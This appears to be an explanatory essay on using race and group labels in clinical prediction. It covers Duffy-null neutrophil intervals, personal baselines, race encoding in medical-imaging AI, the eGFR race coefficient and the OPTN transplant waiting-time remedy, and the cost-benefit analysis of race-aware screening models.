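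Genes also do not easily explain why the race coefficient failed in Congo and Ivory Coast. If inherited variants caused most of the American difference, people in those countries should need at least as large a coefficient. They might carry the variants and still have ordinary creatinine because they have less muscle or eat less meat, but then an equation with the genetic score alone would overestimate their GFR. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* confirms that GATM matters in people living in Africa and cites earlier findings for people of European and Asian ancestry. Sharma and colleagues predict that a genetic score would make the kidney equation more accurate than race or no adjustment would, but they did not test this.

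### Neutrophils and the Duffy blood type

In interpreting another blood test, the neutrophil count, one genotype provides most of the information that doctors used to infer from race. Neutrophils are white blood cells that fight bacteria. Doctors commonly diagnose neutropenia, a shortage of these cells, when the count is below 1,500 per microlitre. Many healthy Black people have counts near or below this limit. Doctors called this "benign ethnic neutropenia", a name that classifies a common healthy state as a disorder and ties it to ethnicity.

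The main cause is a variant in a gene called ACKR1. People with two copies lack the Duffy protein on their red blood cells, and their blood type is called Duffy-null. One species of malaria parasite uses this protein to enter red cells, which probably explains why the variant became nearly universal in much of West and Central Africa. Duffy-null people have fewer neutrophils in their blood but do not get more infections. Once researchers account for Duffy type, they learn little more about a person's neutrophil count from African ancestry.

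About two thirds of African Americans are Duffy-null. A lower reference interval for all Black patients would suit them but not the remaining third, in whom a count of 1,300 may be the first sign of leukaemia or a reaction to a drug. Laboratories would also keep flagging healthy Duffy-null patients from Yemen or Saudi Arabia, where the type is common, because American forms have traditionally counted people from these countries as White. Setting intervals by Duffy type avoids both errors, and blood banks already know how to test for it.

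Misreading neutrophil counts has harmed patients. Doctors have taken bone marrow samples from healthy people to look for disease, and have delayed or reduced chemotherapy for others. Researchers have excluded volunteers from drug trials. Clozapine is often the only drug that helps patients with schizophrenia when others have failed, but it can destroy neutrophils, so some patients have gone without it because doctors thought their counts were already too low. In 2015, new American prescribing rules set the minimum count for starting clozapine at 1,500 for most patients and 1,000 for those with "benign ethnic neutropenia". Patients could benefit from the lower minimum only if a doctor had diagnosed the condition.

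Duffy type can replace the group label because a single variant has a large effect, and a person needs to be tested for it only once. The racial difference in creatinine seems to come from many small causes, some of which change with diet and exercise.

### The person's own baseline

Even a perfect genetic test puts the patient in a group, though a better chosen one. A doctor can avoid this by comparing a new result with the same patient's earlier results. *From Population to Subject-Specific Reference Intervals* (Pusparum, Ertaylan and Thas, 2020) extends the argument for separate group reference intervals to individuals. If men and women should have separate intervals because their results differ, then so should any two people whose usual results differ.

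How much this helps depends on the *index of individuality*, which compares two kinds of variation:

index = variation within a person / variation between people

Both are coefficients of variation, which are standard deviations expressed as percentages of the average. A low index means that each person's results stay within a narrow range, and that these ranges differ widely from person to person. Laboratory scientists usually consider a population interval of little use for spotting changes in one person when the index is below 0.6, and fairly useful when it is above 1.4.

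The interval for creatinine in men, 0.70 to 1.22, spans about four standard deviations around an average of 0.96, which gives a total variation of about 14 per cent. If a healthy man's own creatinine varies by 5 per cent from week to week, the variation between men is √(14² − 5²), or about 13 per cent, because variances add. The index is therefore 5/13, or about 0.4.

Suppose a 50-year-old man's last five creatinine results were 0.72, 0.74, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78, and his next is 1.10. The new result is well inside the interval for men, and his eGFR of 82 is far above the limit of 60. But his eGFR used to be 110, so he may have lost a quarter of his kidney function.

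His race would not affect this conclusion. Even in the 2009 equation, the race coefficient cancels when a doctor divides the new estimate by the old one. So does the effect of any other trait that raises creatinine by a constant proportion, including a GATM variant that nobody has tested for.

A personalized reference interval shows how far a result can stray from the person's average before it needs explaining. From *n* earlier results, the usual formula for a range that should contain the next one 95 per cent of the time is

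average ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)

Here SD is the standard deviation of the person's own results, and *t* is a multiplier that allows for the small number of results (2.78 for five results). The man's average is 0.75 and his SD is 0.022, so his interval runs from 0.68 to 0.82, about a quarter as wide as the interval for all men.

An SD calculated from only five results is so uncertain that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. Coşkun and colleagues ran into this problem when they took weekly samples from 41 healthy people for five weeks and calculated personal intervals for 48 tests. Most of these intervals were narrower than the population's, but about half of the participants had a wider one for at least five tests. The researchers could get steadier intervals by using the average within-person variation of the whole group. That would again require an assumption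 about a group, but only about how much people fluctuate, not about their usual level.

Pusparum and colleagues also borrow information from other people. They measured 30 people monthly for nine months and fitted a model in which each limit of a person's interval is the group's average limit plus a personal shift. When a person has only a few results, such a model keeps the shift small, so the interval stays close to the group's. As results accumulate, the interval moves towards the person's own values. Someone still has to decide which group's interval to start from for a new patient.

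The more a person's test results vary, the more samples it takes to estimate their true average. An estimate within 10 per cent takes one sample if the results vary by 5 per cent, and 16 if they vary by 20 per cent. The samples must all come from a period when the person was stable. Coşkun and colleagues discarded any series with a significant upward or downward trend, because a baseline that includes the start of a disease would make the disease look normal.

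For the same reason, a baseline cannot show whether a person was healthy at the start. If a man's kidneys were already failing at his first test, his personal interval reflects failing kidneys, and his doctor still needs an estimate of GFR or a population limit to detect the problem. People who rarely see a doctor are more likely to be in this position, and they have the fewest earlier results.

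## Does leaving the label out keep group membership out of a model?

Where no measurement can replace a group label, a developer can still delete it. But the other data may reveal the group.

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and each person's record has 25 yes-or-no items, such as whether they live in a certain district or take a certain drug. Each item applies to 60 per cent of group B and 40 per cent of group A, independently of the others. Guessing someone's group from one item is right 60 per cent of the time. Guessing B whenever most of the 25 items apply is right 85 per cent of the time, and with 101 items the same rule is right 98 per cent of the time.

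Suppose 20 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A develop a disease, and that within each group the items are unrelated to the disease. In the pooled data, each item still applies to 53 per cent of the people who fall ill and 49 per cent of the others. A model trained to predict the disease therefore gives every item a small positive weight, and together the weighted items act as an estimate of group membership. Someone with 15 of the items has an 88 per cent chance of belonging to group B, so the model's estimate of their risk is about 19 per cent, close to the average for B.

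A model without the label misjudges the risk of people whose items are unusual for their group. About 3 per cent of group A have 15 or more of the items and get a score of 19 per cent or higher, although their risk is 10 per cent. The same share of group B have 10 or fewer and get a score of 11 per cent or lower, although their risk is 20 per cent. A model with the label would have scored all of these people correctly.

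The same thing can happen with real records. In *Bias in vital signs?*, a standard model distinguished Black from White patients using only vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. Its AUC was 0.74, and 0.78 when the researchers compared patients of exactly the same age. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

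### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) gave the first thorough demonstration that neural networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally cannot do. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. It stayed high on images from other hospitals.

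The researchers could not find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible, and they usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

Later studies have traced part of the signal to how staff take the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that technical settings affect the prediction of race, and that accounting for them makes models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. One such setting is whether the beam enters from the front or the back, and staff often use the front-to-back view for patients too ill to stand. Gichoya and colleagues had argued that two of their hospitals imaged everyone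 by the same process, "presumably independently of race", but this presumption now looks doubtful.

Studies of heart images also point to confounders. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that networks could predict race from magnetic resonance images even after researchers removed the heart from them. Accuracy fell when the researchers cropped the images tightly around the heart. The networks relied mainly on fat under the skin and image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos, including at other institutions, but predicted race less accurately and mostly through known confounders.

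*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ, and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological causes. That may be too strong, because a network may not rely on a difference found between two sets of images, and body fat is biological. Still, if much of the signal comes from a hospital's routines, it can change when those routines change.

### Encoding a label and using it

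A network can encode race without using it. It encodes race if someone can recover race from its internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before it reaches a diagnosis. It uses race if its diagnoses depend on that information.

To test whether a network encodes race, researchers usually train it to diagnose disease, freeze it, and replace its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an early version of the 2022 study, reported an AUC of 0.86 on this test. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reported only 0.64 with several precautions, such as using one frontal image per patient.

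Even a high AUC on this test is weak evidence of what the network learned from X-rays. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and others, who found that diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on ordinary photographs.

It is harder to test whether a model uses group membership than whether it encodes it. If a model takes a group label as input, a researcher can change the label and see whether the score changes, but an X-ray has no label to change. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained and compared 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. For each network, they measured how strongly it encoded age, sex and race, and how much the share of disease cases it missed differed between groups.

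Networks that encoded more demographic information had larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising images without any disease, and 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs. Yang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and the first is penalised when the prediction is correct. This and similar methods closed gaps with little loss of overall ranking accuracy. The researchers conclude that the networks had been using demographic shortcuts.

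However, unequal error rates are weak evidence of that, because unequal base rates also produce them, for example if an enlarged heart is more common in old age. Yang and colleagues found that networks with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, so removing the "shortcut" may have removed real information about risk. They accept that a model should sometimes rely on a demographic variable, such as sex when predicting breast cancer.

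Lotfinia and colleagues give further reason for doubt. They compared networks trained in different ways, each with a simple classifier on top. Within hospitals, the median gap in false positive rates between race groups was 9.2 percentage points for publicly available networks, 9.6 for networks trained on equal numbers of images from each race, and 9.3 for an untrained network with random settings. The classifier could still have picked up race from random features, but the gap did not depend on what the networks had learned.

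### What happens at a new hospital

The argument for removing group information is better for a network that will be used elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from other institutions, the ones that had diagnosed best in Boston generally still did, but the ones that had been fairest there were often no longer the fairest. In five of 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites.

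One network, trained in California to recognise images without disease, made about as many errors for women as for men there. In Boston, the share of ill patients it wrongly cleared was 3.2 percentage points higher among women than among men.

Developers usually have to choose a network before they have data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps between groups at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on data from where it was trained. This makes sense if the link between group and disease differs from place to place, because a network that relies on the link in Boston will make mistakes where the link is different.

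Sutariya and Petersen tried a simpler remedy, cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs. At a second hospital, this lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and left the AUC for diagnosis at 0.74. At the hospital where they trained the network, it did not reduce the encoding of race. They call cropping an effective way to reduce racial shortcut learning, but they measured mainly encoding. The average difference between races in diagnostic AUC fell only from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital, and rose slightly at the first.

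### When leaving race out makes predictions worse

If the other inputs don't reveal the group, a group-blind model gives everyone an average across groups, which is also the problem with the refitted kidney equation. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in 4,230 Californians who had had bowel cancer surgery. Within three years, the cancer came back in 9.5 per cent of White patients and in 12.5 to 13.8 per cent of the other groups. Doctors could use a prediction of recurrence to decide who needs close follow-up.

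The table compares a model without race with one that includes it and lets the effect of race vary with cancer stage. Both flag patients whose predicted risk of recurrence is at least 5 per cent. This threshold is low because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

| | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race |
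|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3% | 8% | 69% | 64% |
| Black | 8% | 7% | 65% | 75% |
| Hispanic | 12% | 9% | 70% | 76% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10% | 2% | 64% | 82% |

Adding race barely changed the share of recurrences the model missed, from 7.2 to 7.3 per cent. Judging by group sizes and recurrence rates, the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among White patients and about ten fewer among everyone else, including only about one fewer among Black patients.

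Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer by several measures. It improved calibration for Black patients, whose risk the race-free model had overestimated when it was low and underestimated when it was high. They also calculated net benefit, which counts the recurrences a model finds and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. By this measure, including race improved results for Hispanic and Asian patients but worsened them for Black and White patients. The differences were small, and the study gives no margins of error for them.

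The researchers also tried using race more thoroughly, by fitting a separate model for each group. These models ranked patients less well in every group, and the loss was greater in the minority groups, where the models had fewer patients to learn from.

Including race can also help a model when another input is less reliable for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied family history of bowel cancer among 77,836 adults in the American South. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9 against 8.4 per cent) and more likely to say they didn't know, although they developed the disease slightly more often.

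The researchers fitted one model without race and another that added a term for being Black and a term that let family history count differently for Black participants. The table shows the odds of cancer within ten years that each model predicts, relative to those of a White participant with no reported family history and otherwise the same data.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
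| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk, and the model with race was better calibrated for both groups. If a clinic offered screening to the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, Black people, who were 69 per cent of the whole sample, would make up 66 per cent of that half without race in the model and 74 per cent with it. Adding race hardly improved ranking, with the AUC for Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

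Underreporting of family history can explain very little of the difference between the groups in what a reported history predicts, although Zink and colleagues name it as an important cause of these results. Suppose a true family history multiplies risk by 1.8 in both groups, and that 20 per cent of Black participants have one but only 5.9 per cent report it. The unreported cases would raise the average risk of those who report none by about 12 per cent, so a reported history would still multiply risk by about 1.6. In the data, a reported history multiplied Black participants' odds by 1.02 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.75 to 1.34). Many of the reported histories may be wrong, or something else may differ between the groups. The race terms improve the predictions in either case, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

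Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that two medical societies refused to remove race from calculators for chest surgery and fracture risk because the loss of accuracy would have disproportionately affected underserved groups.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

In other cases, neither including nor omitting race solves the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues described the best-known example in 2019, an American algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care. It did not use race, but it predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Were and colleagues also include medical cost as a stand-in for need in their list of data uses that can harm particular groups.

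A White patient's care might cost $10,000 a year while an equally ill Black patient's costs $7,000, because the Black patient sees doctors less often. A group-blind model trained on past bills will predict roughly those amounts for next year and put the White patient first. Its predictions can be accurate and calibrated within both groups. Adding race would, if anything, help the model predict the lower spending on Black patients more precisely. The developer has to train the model to predict illness instead, and checking its predictions against actual costs will never show that this is necessary.

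### Labels in training but not in use

Some developers use group labels to train a model but leave them out of its inputs. Adversarial training works this way, and so does Nakamoto and colleagues' method for predicting kidney failure. They think this approach suits kidney disease because the field has just removed race from the eGFR equation.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley objected in 2018 that such methods can shift burdens within groups. Without the label, a model can raise a group's scores only through inputs that are more common in that group. Suppose 70 per cent of group B and 30 per cent of group A live in the north of a city, and the developer wants to raise B's average score by 4 points relative to A's. A group-aware model could add 4 points to everyone in B. A group-blind model whose only input is where people live has to add 10 points to everyone in the north, which raises B's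 average by 7 points and A's by 3. Members of B who live in the south get nothing, while members of A who live in the north gain 10 points.

People who object to group-aware models because they treat people according to their group have reason to hesitate here too, since the developer chose the weight on living in the north for its effect on the groups. The objection matters less if the favoured inputs also identify people whose illness the model would otherwise have missed. In that case, members of A who live in the north may need the extra points as much as members of B do.

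Using labels only in an audit avoids this problem, but the audit can be misleading in other ways. Lotfinia and colleagues audited their 117 chest X-ray models for differences between race groups. When they pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 models ranked patients significantly better in some groups than in others, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The groups came from the two hospitals in different proportions, so a difference between hospitals had appeared as one between races.

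Many patients also had several X-rays, and a test that treats each image as a separate person overstates the evidence. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference between groups was due to chance. A test that counted images still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a test that counted patients.

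## Who gains and who loses treatment when a group term is added or removed?

A new equation that shifts errors from one group to another affects patients only if it changes a decision about them. A lower eGFR helps someone who needs a kidney specialist or a transplant. It hurts someone who needs a drug that the kidneys clear, because doctors reduce the dose or stop the drug as kidney function falls. It can also keep a healthy person from giving a kidney to a relative, or exclude a volunteer from many drug trials. Sometimes the same cut-off helps and hurts one patient. The imaginary man whose estimate was 29.8 or 34.5, depending on the race a clerk entered, gets a referral to a specialist with the lower figure but loses access to metformin, a standard diabetes drug that American patients should not take when their eGFR is below 30.

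*Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used a national health survey to compare Black adults' kidney function estimates with and without the race coefficient. Dropping the coefficient would raise the share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.9 to 18.4 per cent. Harvard Medical School, where the study was done, reported that the change would add nearly a million diagnoses nationally, move 1.2 million existing patients to a more severe stage, and qualify up to 14,000 more Black adults for a transplant.

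However, up to 560,000 Black adults could no longer donate a kidney. The number who do not qualify for metformin or for SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of diabetes drugs, would rise by 28 per cent. The number who should take a lower dose of an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, would rise by 54 per cent.

These figures are for people who meet a criterion, not people whose treatment changes. Few of the 560,000 would ever have offered a kidney, but the loss is serious for a patient whose sister or son is among them. Arjun Manrai, who led the study, thought doctors might leave patients on drugs they tolerated well and monitor them more closely.

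The projections also assume that laboratories would simply drop the coefficient. Diao, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for the refitted 2021 equation.

| Change under the 2021 equation | Black adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of chronic kidney disease | 434,000 more | 5.51 million fewer |
| Stage of disease | 584,000 more severe | 4.59 million less severe |
| Referrals to a kidney specialist | 41,800 more | 75,800 fewer |
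| People who should take a lower dose of a drug | 222,000 more | 1.47 million fewer |
| People eligible to donate a kidney | 246,000 fewer | 3.96 million more |

For Black adults, switching to the refitted 2021 equation leads to fewer than half as many new diagnoses as dropping the coefficient would. One reason is that the 2021 equation's estimates fall more slowly with age, and many of the people with estimates near 60 are old. For a Black man of 75, dropping the coefficient lowers the estimate by 14 per cent, while switching to the 2021 equation lowers it by only about 7 per cent.

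Among adults who are not Black, every change goes in the opposite direction and affects more people. A White man who loses his diagnosis may get a full dose of a drug and become eligible to donate a kidney. But the 2021 equation tends to overestimate GFR in this group, so some of the 5.51 million who lose a diagnosis probably do have kidney disease.

At one diabetes clinic, switching from the 2009 eGFR equation to the 2021 equation, which omits race, would change few decisions about drugs. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* reports that 8.02 per cent of the clinic's Black patients were ineligible for metformin under the 2009 equation and 8.36 per cent under the 2021 equation, a difference of about three patients in a thousand. An earlier change in the opposite direction may have mattered more. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022),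 in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, cite evidence that more Black patients got metformin after doctors switched from creatinine alone to race-adjusted eGFR. Since eGFR also takes age into account, the race coefficient may not explain the whole increase.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The race coefficient made Black patients start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant later, and the wait averages three to five years. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) found that 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease fell below the qualifying eGFR of 20 sooner when it was calculated without the coefficient.

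The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates for its purposes in July 2022. In January 2023 it gave transplant centres a year to search their waiting lists for Black candidates whose waiting time the coefficient had delayed. A candidate qualifies if an old laboratory test shows an eGFR above 20 with the coefficient and 20 or below without it. Waiting time then starts on the date of that test, as it would for the 50-year-old whose estimate the coefficient had raised from 18.5 to 21.4.

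This remedy itself uses race as its first criterion. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), a briefing for OPTN's board, centres consider only candidates whom the waiting list records as Black or African American. Two people with identical blood tests can therefore get different start dates because of their recorded race, a few months after OPTN removed race from the estimate. The two policies are consistent if the aim is to undo a particular wrong, because the coefficient delayed only patients recorded as Black, and centres cannot find them without that record.

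However, the rule uses the race now recorded for a candidate on the waiting list, whereas the delay depended on the race that a clinic used when it read the old test. Suppose a man with one Black and one White parent went to a clinic that applied the coefficient to him, and the waiting list records him as White. He lost as much time as other candidates whose clinics applied it, but the rule gives him none of it back. OPTN could instead give credit to everyone whose clinic had used the higher estimate, but laboratories usually printed both estimates, and a printout does not show which one the doctor followed. Poff reports that people who commented on the policy worried about excluding candidates of mixed background. The responsible committee proposed that each centre write down how it confirms a candidate's race, but let the centre choose the method.

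A candidate also doesn't need evidence that his GFR had really fallen to 20. Because the new equation tends to underestimate Black patients' GFR, some who gained time probably still had a GFR above 20 when they were tested. The credit gives them roughly the start date that a White patient with the same creatinine would have had.

### Did more Black patients get kidneys?

Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues published a national evaluation of the policy in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* reports that of 181,314 candidates on the waiting list, 31 per cent were Black and 21,119 received credit. The median credit was 1.7 years and the largest was 21 years.

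The researchers used an interrupted time series, fitting one trend to the transplant rate before the policy and another to the rate after it, then looking for a jump when the policy took effect. Among Black candidates, the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). Among all other candidates, it did not change significantly (−1.8 to 0.7).

The policy began everywhere at once, so the researchers could not compare centres with and without it. But a general rise in the supply of kidneys should have helped both groups. Another cause could explain the result only if it started at about the same time and helped only Black candidates. The type of transplant also suggests that the policy was responsible. Waiting time helps decide who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, but not who gets one from a living relative or friend. Transplants from deceased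 donors rose among Black candidates, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly in either group.

After the jump, the rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate among other candidates fell by the same amount, so Black candidates kept their gains relative to everyone else. Since the policy had given the other candidates nothing, the decline probably had a cause common to both groups. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella attributes the later flattening to the policy being a one-time correction that is now complete, but a common cause seems a simpler explanation.

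It is less clear whether anyone lost a kidney as a result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) quotes a commentary by Ebony Boulware, who wrote that the findings suggest the policy "did not harm individuals of other races". But waiting-time credits move people up a queue without adding kidneys. With a fixed supply, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for the 31 per cent of candidates who are Black would mean a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the other 69 per cent. The confidence interval for the other candidates excludes a loss that large but includes a loss of 1.8 per 1,000, which is three quarters as large. Other candidates may therefore have lost a substantial number of kidneys without the study detecting it. This would not make the policy unfair, since anyone who dropped back had been ahead partly because of the coefficient.

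Only about a third of Black candidates received credit. Some of the rest had not known about their kidney disease until they needed dialysis, so they had no earlier test to submit. Others had been tested, but their transplant centre could not find the results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) examines the largest transplant centre in Illinois. OPTN's list contained 274 of its patients. For 104 of them (38 per cent), the centre had no laboratory record that would qualify them. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the waiting list and 9 had died. The remaining 109 received a median credit of 1.7 years, close to the 1.9 years of delay that earlier modelling had predicted.

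Those who gained time did not differ significantly from the others in insurance, education or the deprivation of their neighbourhood. They were more likely to have a usable estimate from the day they joined the list. For the others, the centre more often had only blood tests from dialysis. Studies at other centres found that between 26 and 54 per cent of listed patients gained time. Obayemi and colleagues suggest paying staff to help patients find old results from emergency rooms, family doctors and commercial laboratories. Without such help, people who had the least medical care, or whose care was spread over many places, benefit least from a remedy that depends on old records.

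### When better predictions change few decisions

A small change in an estimate can delay a candidate's transplant by years, but in many other decisions it matters little which side of a threshold a patient falls on.

Suppose a clinic tests people for a disease if their risk is above 2 per cent. This threshold is right if finding a case is worth 50 times the cost of a test, because at a risk of 2 per cent the clinic does 50 tests to find one case and breaks even. The clinic has 10,000 patients, half in group A and half in group B. A group-blind model gives each patient one of three risk scores. At every score, the true risk is a quarter lower than the score in group A and a quarter higher in group B.

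| Patients | Score without the label | True risk, group A | True risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.75% | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.35% | 2.25% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 3.75% | 6.25% |

Adding the group label corrects all 10,000 scores but changes the decision for only 500 people, the members of group B who scored 1.8 per cent without it. The clinic now tests them and finds about 11 more cases. Finding those cases is worth 562 tests and takes 500, so the net gain is about 62 tests. Testing the 4,000 patients with a score of 5 per cent already brings a net gain of 6,000 tests. The label adds only 1 per cent to that, because 95 per cent of patients get the same decision with or without it and the rest are so close to the threshold that testing them is barely worthwhile.

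Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, analysed survey data on about 18,000 Americans. A model that predicted diabetes risk from only age and body-mass index was badly miscalibrated. For example, among Asian Americans with a predicted risk of 1 per cent, about 2 per cent had diabetes. Adding family history, income, insurance and several other variables did not fix the problem, but adding race did.

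At a screening threshold of about 1.5 per cent, 84 per cent of Asian, 93 per cent of White, 96 per cent of Hispanic and 97 per cent of Black people would get the same advice from the models with and without race. If a screening test costs $100, including the patient's time, adding race to the model is worth about $1.50 per person. Asian Americans gain nearly $8 each and White Americans $1.60, mostly from avoiding needless tests. Black and Hispanic Americans gain almost nothing.

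Two years later, the same researchers extended the analysis to three other diseases in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025). They counted correctly treating or screening one ill person as one unit of benefit, then subtracted the costs of treating or screening everyone selected.

| Decision | Same decision with and without race | Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | Added by race, per 10,000 people |
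|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for cardiovascular disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

Coots and colleagues assumed that the models that include race are exactly right, which probably overstates how much race adds. They also assumed that treatment helps everyone with the disease equally, but they note that including race could be more useful if some groups benefit more from early treatment than others.

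A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. In the invented clinic, 11 people learn that they are ill and 489 have an unnecessary test, so the benefits and harms nearly cancel. Weighing them against each other this way is reasonable for setting policy if the clinic's threshold is right. If a missed case is worse than the clinic assumed, the label is more useful than it calculated.

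The result changes when a treatment is scarce. Suppose the clinic can do only 2,000 tests. Without the label, it picks 2,000 of the 4,000 patients with a score of 5 per cent at random and finds 100 cases. With the label, it picks the 2,000 in group B, whose risk is 6.25 per cent, and finds 125. The 25 extra cases need no extra tests, so at 50 tests per case the gain is worth 1,250 tests, 20 times the earlier gain. But group A goes from about 1,000 tests to none, although many of its members have a risk well above 2 per cent.

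Coots and colleagues calculated that if only the quarter of adults at highest cardiovascular risk could have statins, using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to a baseline of 533. Kidneys for transplant are always scarce, and joining the waiting list at an eGFR of 20 makes a difference to the patient. The finding that little is at stake near a threshold therefore does not apply to the waiting list.

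### The case for using every predictor

Manski and colleagues argue that doctors should use race whenever it helps to predict illness. Suppose a doctor chooses between treatments A and B for patients who look alike except for a further variable *z*, such as race. The doctor can choose one treatment for all of them or the better treatment for each value of *z*. If U is the expected benefit of a treatment, then

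average over *z* of max(U_A, U_B) ≥ max(average U_A, average U_B)

The left-hand side is the benefit of choosing separately and the right-hand side the benefit of one choice for everybody. Choosing separately can never be worse on average, because the doctor remains free to choose the same treatment for every value of *z*. Manski and colleagues also work out how much better it is:

gain = share of patients whose treatment changes × their average gain

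In the invented clinic, 5 per cent of the patients gain an average of 0.125 tests each, or 0.00625 tests per patient and 62 for all 10,000. Coots and colleagues in effect measure the same product, the share of patients affected multiplied by their average gain, and find it small. The two groups of researchers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sharad Goel, one of Coots's co-authors, told Harvard Kennedy School that both sides of the debate make statistical errors. Some people reject race as a predictor because it is a social construct, although it improves predictions, while others want to use all information even when it adds very little.

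The proof assumes that doctors know the true risks, that treating one patient takes nothing away from another, and that patients care about their health but not about how the doctor predicted it. Each assumption can fail, and the second does fail for transplants.

Many critics reject the assumption that only health matters. Two of them, Jones and Cerdeña, object in The EDU Ledger that doctors who use race lend legitimacy to the idea that race is real. Manski and Mullahy reply that doctors will need race only until researchers can measure what it stands for, such as exposure to pollution. This does not answer the objection for the years until then. According to Coots's figures, if using race in diabetes screening does the average patient more than $1.50 worth of harm through lost trust or stigma, leaving it out is better even by a purely utilitarian standard.

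Another objection is that race predicts illness partly because of racism, so doctors who use it accept the results of injustice. Manski and colleagues add to their model an earlier period when society can prevent illness, for example by raising the minimum wage or improving the safety net. They conclude that such policies may be well worth their cost, but that a doctor who later sees a patient should still choose the best treatment for that patient as he or she is now. This is a convincing description of the doctor's duty, but it applies less well to guidelines, because the people who write them can also consider how a formula will affect later research and policy.

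Manski and colleagues also consider people who dislike unequal treatment in itself. For example, a Black patient might be healthier with treatment A than with treatment B, but still prefer that he and a White patient both get B, rather than that he gets A and the White patient gets B. The treatment that is best for his health is then not the best outcome for him, so the proof does not apply to people with this preference.

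### Does each group gain from its own label?

Doctors have only a model's estimates of the true risks, learned from limited data, and a model can use a group label badly. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 101 people. The model with group labels adds points for being young and for being female, and predicts illness in anyone with enough points.

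| | People | Actually ill | Prediction without labels | Prediction with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 24 | none | healthy | ill |
| Young men | 25 | all | healthy | ill |
| Old women | 25 | all | healthy | ill |
| Old men | 27 | none | healthy | healthy |

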